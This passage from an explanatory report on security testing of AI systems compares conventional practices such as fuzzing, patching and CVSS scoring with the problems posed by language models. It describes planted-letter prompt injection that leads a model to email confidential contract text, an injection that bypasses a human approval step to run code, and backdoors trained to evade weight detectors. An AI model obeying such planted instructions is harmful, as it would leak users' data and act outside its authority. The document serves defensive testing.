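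Some tests need a short and a long version. After each new adapter, testers might send 30 planted instructions, which takes little time, but a clean result bounds the failure rate only at about 10%. The quarterly campaign could use 300 and lower the bound to 1%. The company can't reach 300 by adding up 30 trials on each of ten adapters, because nine of those adapters are no longer in use. The short version can catch a sudden, large change, but passing it doesn't renew the 1% bound.

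Row 4 can work the same way, with a reduced-cache run after each engine update and a full-size run every quarter.

### When flaws arrive faster than fixes

AI tools now find software flaws much faster than people did, which affects both kinds of schedule. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reported more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

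If the number of vulnerability records doubles and the exploited share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. At 1.4%, 100,000 records a year would include about 1,400 exploited flaws, or nearly four a day. No company could investigate every new record by hand, and nearly all of that work would be wasted. The inventory therefore becomes more valuable, because a program can compare new records against it and discard flaws in software the company doesn't run. That comparison should run at least daily for anything outsiders can reach, because the first attack on Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy came within 13 hours.

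Maintainers are not keeping up with the reports. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) described VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. Of the 5,083 flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers, only 217 (about 4%) had a recorded fix. Some of the reports were probably recent and some of the flaws may be minor, so the figure doesn't measure the remaining danger. But it does mean that a fully updated server can contain flaws that other people already know about.

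Controls that limit an intruder's next step can help even when a flaw has no fix and faster updating is no use. This is a reason to run the tests in rows 8, 15 and 16 more often than their scores alone would justify. If an attacker takes over the engine through an unknown flaw, the block on outgoing files may be all that protects the adapters.

Slow tests can delay a fix once it arrives. A new engine version causes five rows to expire, and a complete rerun might take several days while the old version stays exposed. The company should decide in advance which tests an urgent update must pass. For the engine, these could be rows 1 and 15 and a short run of row 6, all within an hour. The serving lead then installs the update and finishes the cache tests over the following days.

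When the company rehearses with an old advisory, it should include a case in which the update fails the test in row 15, so that someone has to choose between a server with a known flaw and one with an open administrative address. Blocking that address in the firewall may make the new version safe enough to install, but staff need to know beforehand who can approve that and how to check that the block works.

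## Where does ordinary software-security testing carry over, and where does it fail?

Most ordinary security-testing practices work better on the software around a model than on the model itself. When a team replaces a flawed serving engine with a corrected version, rerunning the test that exposed the flaw can usually confirm the repair within minutes. If the flaw lies in what the model has learned, there may be no corrected version to install.

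| Practice | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Carries over | The list grows to include models, adapters, templates and tool descriptions |
| Signing | Carries over for origin | A signature does not show how a model will behave |
| Access-control tests | Carry over almost unchanged | Code makes the decision, so the same call should get the same result |
| Dependency scanning | Carries over for software | No public catalogue covers an adapter that the company trained itself |
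| Static analysis | Carries over for code | Weights contain no statements to read |
| Fuzzing | Carries over with new inputs and oracles | Many failures depend on timing or meaning and cause no crash |
| Regression tests | Carry over as success rates | One clean rerun proves little |
| Severity scores | Carry over in part | They have no field for how often an attack works |
| Patching | Carries over almost unchanged for server code | A model has no faulty line to correct |
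| Disclosure | Carries over where somebody maintains the faulty code | A misleading prompt may have no fixed version to recommend |

### One channel for instructions and data

SQL injection shows why a familiar kind of attack can need an unfamiliar defence. Suppose a search tool builds a database command by pasting the user's phrase between quotation marks. A quotation mark inside the phrase can end the text early, and the database then runs the rest of the phrase as part of the command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the phrase separately. The database fixes the command's structure before it uses the phrase, so the phrase cannot change that structure.

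A language model does not separate instructions from data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can mark outside text as data or train the model to give it less weight, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

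Reviewers can rule out SQL injection in the search tool by checking that every database query uses parameters, but reviewing the orchestration loop can't rule out prompt injection. Testers therefore still need both planted-text tests and direct tests.

### What fixing a model means

If a planted letter makes the model email part of a contract to an outsider, the company can retrain the model, filter the letters or remove some of the model's permissions.

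Retraining adds examples in which the model ignores such letters. It changes many weights, so it can also alter behaviour nobody meant to change. The model may learn to resist the wording in the examples but not a paraphrase. To check for both problems, testers need letters the training team has never seen, as well as the usual tests of refusals and everyday tasks.

A filter tries to catch malicious instructions before the model reads them. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026), an article by the security company NVISO, adds that defences such as a second model that checks the text often create new points of attack.

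Removing rights is more dependable because ordinary code can enforce it. David C recommends that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. Applied strictly, this rule would block the example company's request about late deliveries, because the people who wrote the complaints have no right to open tickets. A workable compromise is to let the model open the ticket but block outgoing email and further document searches for the rest of that task. The model is still as easy to mislead, but it can do less harm. If the remaining risk is too high, David C suggests that the task may not suit a language model.

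A fix can also stop working without any change to the code, since fine-tuning alone can make a model less safe. devansh points out in *AI pentest scoping playbook* that a document-search system may also start to leak personal data when somebody adds a new dataset. Comparing code versions would reveal neither change, so the system needs retesting after large additions to the search index, just as it does after new adapters are added.

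### Practices that need changes

Static analysis reads source code without running it and traces how data could reach a dangerous function. It works because each line of code has a defined meaning. A backdoor in a model's weights that makes it close tickets can't be traced to a line in this way, because the behaviour comes from many weights acting together, and those weights also help produce harmless answers. Detectors that read weights look for statistical traces instead, but Khilar showed that an attacker can train these traces away while the backdoor keeps working. A reviewer can read system prompts and tool descriptions, but has to test the model to see how it will respond to them.

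Fuzzing an AI system requires different inputs from fuzzing ordinary software. GRIEF fuzzes inference engines with timed groups of requests. For the model, the OWASP AI Exchange suggests varying attack texts with synonyms, encodings and format changes. It gives the results limited weight because attackers have tools that do the same, so resistance to these variations mostly deters people who make no effort.

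The test oracle, which decides whether a test passed, also has to change. NVISO describes a chatbot that leaked its confidential instructions two days after launch, when a user found a variation of a known trick that the test suite didn't include. The leak didn't cause a crash, so a fuzzer that looked only for crashes would have recorded a pass.

Regression tests repeat old attacks to confirm that they no longer work, and they need enough trials to detect a failed repair. Suppose planted letters succeeded 2.5% of the time before retraining. If the retraining did nothing, a retest with 30 letters would still have a 47% chance of showing no successful attacks. The team would need 119 letters to bring that chance below 5%.

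Disclosure works well when a prompt exposes a fault in software. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists one such fault, CVE-2026-78379, in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, although devansh argues that jailbreaks do not fit the CVE system. An attacker could use a prompt to get past the human approval step and run Python code on the agent's machine. Users could fix this by upgrading to version 0.8.5, because the fault was in the approval step.

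If a text alone can make the base model ignore its instructions, there may be no safe version for a public report to recommend, and publishing the text would help attackers. The example company can still report the text privately to the model's developer and add it to its own tests.

### Is AI security a separate discipline?

One view is that AI security is mostly ordinary security that companies have neglected. The real attacks described in earlier sections support this. Attackers hid password-stealing code in a LiteLLM release, ran commands on an exposed gateway, and used LMDeploy's image loader to probe a decoy's internal network. None required misleading a model. IBM also argues that companies pay too little attention to securing AI applications, platforms and training environments.

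NVISO cites IBM's 2025 breach report, in which 97% of the organisations that had suffered an AI-related breach said they lacked proper AI access controls. This doesn't show that missing controls caused the breaches, because the share may be nearly as high among organisations that had no breach.

The record of incidents may also underrepresent attacks that mislead a model, because companies may not notice them. Investigators know how to find the traces left by a stolen key or a cryptocurrency miner, but a ticket written by a misled model looks much like any other ticket.

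The opposing view is that a penetration tester's methods do not fit systems that vary. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (2025) holds that the security properties of AI differ significantly from those of conventional software. NVISO argues that traditional testing relies on four assumptions that AI breaks:

- testers can define the correct output for each input;
- behaviour is deterministic;
- the logic is mainly in the source code;
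- security boundaries are explicit.

It also cites figures from HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying people to report flaws, where valid reports of prompt injection rose by 540% in 2025. This shows that researchers often find the problem, but it doesn't measure how often criminals exploit it.

Variation in a model's output limits ordinary security testing less than NVISO suggests. Testers usually need to define a forbidden result, such as a connection from the code runner to an outside machine, rather than a single correct output. They can check for that result however the model words its answer.

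Ordinary software can also respond differently to the same attack from one attempt to the next. Checkmarx describes a flaw in the remote-login program OpenSSH, CVE-2024-6387, that an attacker can exploit only by winning a race between two events inside the program. Penetration testers already handle such flaws by repeating the attack.

NVISO accepts that login checks, input validation, output filters and rate limits stay deterministic, and that ordinary tests still apply to them. Its researchers later found CVE-2026-89032, an ordinary isolation flaw in LiteLLM's semantic cache that NVISO says could expose sensitive data.

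NVISO's point about where the logic lies is much stronger. A programmer can read and correct code that has a race condition, but nobody can do the same with a model that obeys a planted letter. Of the 16 rows in the example company's control table, this difference affects only those on planted backdoors and lost safety training, which require somebody to judge what the model has learned. The table concentrates on infrastructure, so a company mainly worried about harmful answers would have a larger share of such tests.

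The OWASP AI Exchange separates AI-specific testing from conventional security testing, partly because other guides already cover the latter, but advises companies to combine them. Its example is an MCP server that may also be vulnerable to SQL injection or server-side request forgery. It warns that many failures in document search come from broken permissions or unsafe file readers, which a red team that only writes prompts would miss.

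The evidence favours this combined approach. Finding the flaw in the earlier example, where a contract passage reaches an outsider by email, takes one tester who recognises that the letter can steer the model and another who knows that the ticketing system sends copies automatically. The company can keep separate oracles and schedules for the two kinds of test, but one team should have both skills.

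### Which web analogies hold

In September 2026, Singh and colleagues compared OWASP's ten main risks for language-model applications with web weaknesses. They matched risks to weaknesses by how the attack enters, how the system processes it, which security boundary it breaks and what results. Nine of the ten had a counterpart in the CWE catalogue. The exception was misinformation, because it exploits people's trust rather than a flaw in code.

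A match is most useful to a tester if the usual web fix still works. The last column below applies that stricter test.

| Language-model risk | Web counterpart | Usual web fix | Does the fix still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Script and SQL injection (CWE-79, CWE-89) | Keep data separate from commands | No |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Exposed information (CWE-200) | Check permissions | For stored documents, but not for text the model has memorised |
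| Supply chain | Untrusted or unchecked code (CWE-829, CWE-494) | Check source and hash | For tampering, but not for a backdoor in the approved file |
| Data and model poisoning | Unverified data (CWE-345, CWE-347) | Verify the source; delete bad entries | Verification helps, but deletion comes too late after training |
| Improper output handling | Unsafe output and unpacking (CWE-116, CWE-502) | Escape or validate the output | Yes |
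| Excessive agency | Missing permission and login checks (CWE-862, CWE-306) | Check every call | For forbidden calls, but not for misuse of permitted ones |
| System prompt leakage | Exposed information (CWE-200) | Keep secrets out of exposed files | Yes, if the prompt contains no secrets |
| Embedding weaknesses | Visible differences in responses (CWE-203, CWE-208) | Remove the differences | In part |
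| Misinformation | Social engineering | None in code | No |
| Unbounded consumption | Resource exhaustion (CWE-400, CWE-834) | Set limits | Yes, if the limits count tokens and memory |

The comparison with ordinary software security is most misleading for prompt injection. Singh and colleagues call it a modern form of classical injection, while David C considers that comparison dangerous. They agree that the attack works by making outside text act as an instruction. The danger is that a developer will infer that the remedy for classical injection works here too. Signed prompts, a defence that Singh and colleagues list, can prove that nobody has altered the company's own instructions, but they do not stop the model from obeying instructions in a letter retrieved through document search.

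Poisoning is also harder to undo than a similar attack in which someone stores a harmful script in a web forum. The forum's owner can stop that attack by deleting the post, but deleting a customer's poisoned training records after training leaves the backdoor in the adapter. The company has to train a new adapter without those records or go back to an older one.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, used in document search to find related text. An attacker who obtains the list may be able to reconstruct the passage. This leak is harder to remove than a revealing difference in response time, which a web developer can often fix, because an embedding has to preserve meaning to be useful. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends giving testers read access to the stored embeddings and having them try to recover the text. The company should protect embeddings as carefully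 as the documents unless that attempt clearly fails.

Improper output handling is the closest match to an ordinary software security problem. If the model writes a web script into a ticket, the ticketing system can display it as harmless text, just as it would a script typed by a person. Leaked system prompts are also manageable. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise developers to treat prompts as configuration that users may recover, and to keep passwords and private data out of them.

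### Reporting a finding that works only sometimes

"The model can leak contracts" is too vague a finding to rank or retest. The OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to report the steps that reproduce a finding and how often they worked. A fuller entry for the planted letter, with invented figures, might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Success rate | 6 of the 240 letters that reached the model, or 2.5% (95% interval 0.9% to 5.4%) |
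| Best single text | 30 of 50 repeats, or 60% (95% interval 45% to 74%) |
| Conditions | Production model, adapter, instructions and tools; random token choice on |
| Attacker's effort | An email address, no account, and two days to write 300 letters |
| Harm | Part of a confidential contract reaches an outsider, and nobody can recall it |
| Detection | No alert in any successful trial |

An attacker who found the best letter could expect it to succeed 60% of the time, so a report that gave only the 2.5% success rate for the whole collection would badly understate the danger. Testers should run the 50 repeats after choosing the letter, because the trial that drew their attention to it was a success by definition and counting it would inflate the rate.

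An attacker's effort depends on how many letters they send, including those that document search never retrieves. Six successes from 300 letters is a rate of 2%, so an attacker with a similar mix of texts would need about 35 letters for an even chance of at least one success. If the attacker already knows the best text, one or two letters may be enough. The OWASP AI Exchange advises companies to assume that attackers know the texts used in the tests. It also warns against dismissing a severe outcome just because testers rarely saw it.

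The last two fields also affect the decision. Under the AI Exchange, a test can pass if detection and response make the remaining risk acceptable. Here, an alert would reduce the harm only if it reached staff in time to stop the email.

### What a severity score leaves out

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10. Using version 3.1, an assessor might record that the planted letter attack works over a network, requires no account, depends on a user's question to bring up the letter, and causes a serious loss of confidentiality but no other damage. The score is then 6.5 if the assessor rates the attack's complexity as low, or 5.3 if high.

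The assessor can record how often the attack works only through the complexity rating. Google Cloud's definition says low complexity means that an attacker "can expect repeatable success". A text that works 60% of the time doesn't clearly belong in either category. If the assessor rates its complexity as high, the text gets a score of 5.3, the same as one that works once in a thousand attempts. Retraining that cut the success rate from 60% to 1% would then leave the score unchanged.

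CVSS version 4.0 adds a field called Attack Requirements. According to the standard's text, quoted in Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, the field covers attacks that may need several launches to succeed. But Debricked's *The CVSS score gets updated to CVSS v4.0* explains that the field records only whether such requirements are present, so it doesn't give the chance that an attack succeeds. That number matters less for the OpenSSH flaw because an update removes the flaw. A model may keep some chance of failure after every repair, so the company needs to know how large that chance is.

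Switching scoring methods can change how attacks rank, but neither CVSS nor OWASP's Risk Rating uses a measured success rate. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) scored the same attacks with both methods, though OWASP's also considers the attacker's skill. One attack was medium under CVSS and low under OWASP. Under OWASP's method, an attack scoring 33.1 was medium while another scoring 32.1 was high, because the label depends on separate bands for likelihood and impact.

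OWASP has proposed an addition to CVSS for AI agents, called AIVSS. Version 0.8, from March 2026, starts with a CVSS 4.0 score, C, and raises it according to what the agent can do:

AIVSS = [C + (10 − C) × (F ÷ 10) × T] × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They include autonomy, access to tools, memory and variation in behaviour. T depends on whether attackers already use the flaw, and M on how strong the defences are. In one of OWASP's examples, an employee poisons the documents that a public-relations agent searches. C is 5.8, F is 7.5, T is 0.97 for a demonstrated attack, and M is 1 for weak defences:

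5.8 + (4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97) = 8.86, which rounds to 8.9

The finding's severity rises from medium to high because the agent acts by itself on what it reads. When the increase is much larger than the original score, such as a rise from 2.1 to 7.1, OWASP advises companies to limit the agent's tools, memory or autonomy rather than focus on the underlying flaw.

AIVSS still has no field for a measured success rate. Its factor for variation gives a less predictable agent a higher score, even though that unpredictability may make the attack fail more often. The adjustment for defences is also small. The strongest rating sets M to 0.67, which lowers the example's score to 5.9, slightly above its score before accounting for the agent. OWASP calls this limit provisional and plans to revise it as companies report results. It also advises against averaging scores or ranking findings by small differences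 within the same severity band.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) scores a whole attack path instead of a single flaw. For each step, it takes CVSS values from a similar CVE, then combines them with the harm the attacker would cause by reaching the goal. Where no matching CVE exists, it uses values from a comparable software flaw and records the reason. This suits the planted letter, which has to pass through document search, the model and the ticketing system. But the method keeps CVSS's two levels of attack complexity, and a borrowed value may be a poor guide to how a particular model behaves.

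The example company can include a CVSS score for customers and tracking systems that require one, but rank the finding in its own report by the measured fields. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests also considering how much the agent can do without approval, whether the effect lasts into later sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse it. For the planted letter, a 60% success rate and an email that nobody can unsend are reason enough to block outgoing email before the next release, whether the CVSS score is 5.3 or 6.5.
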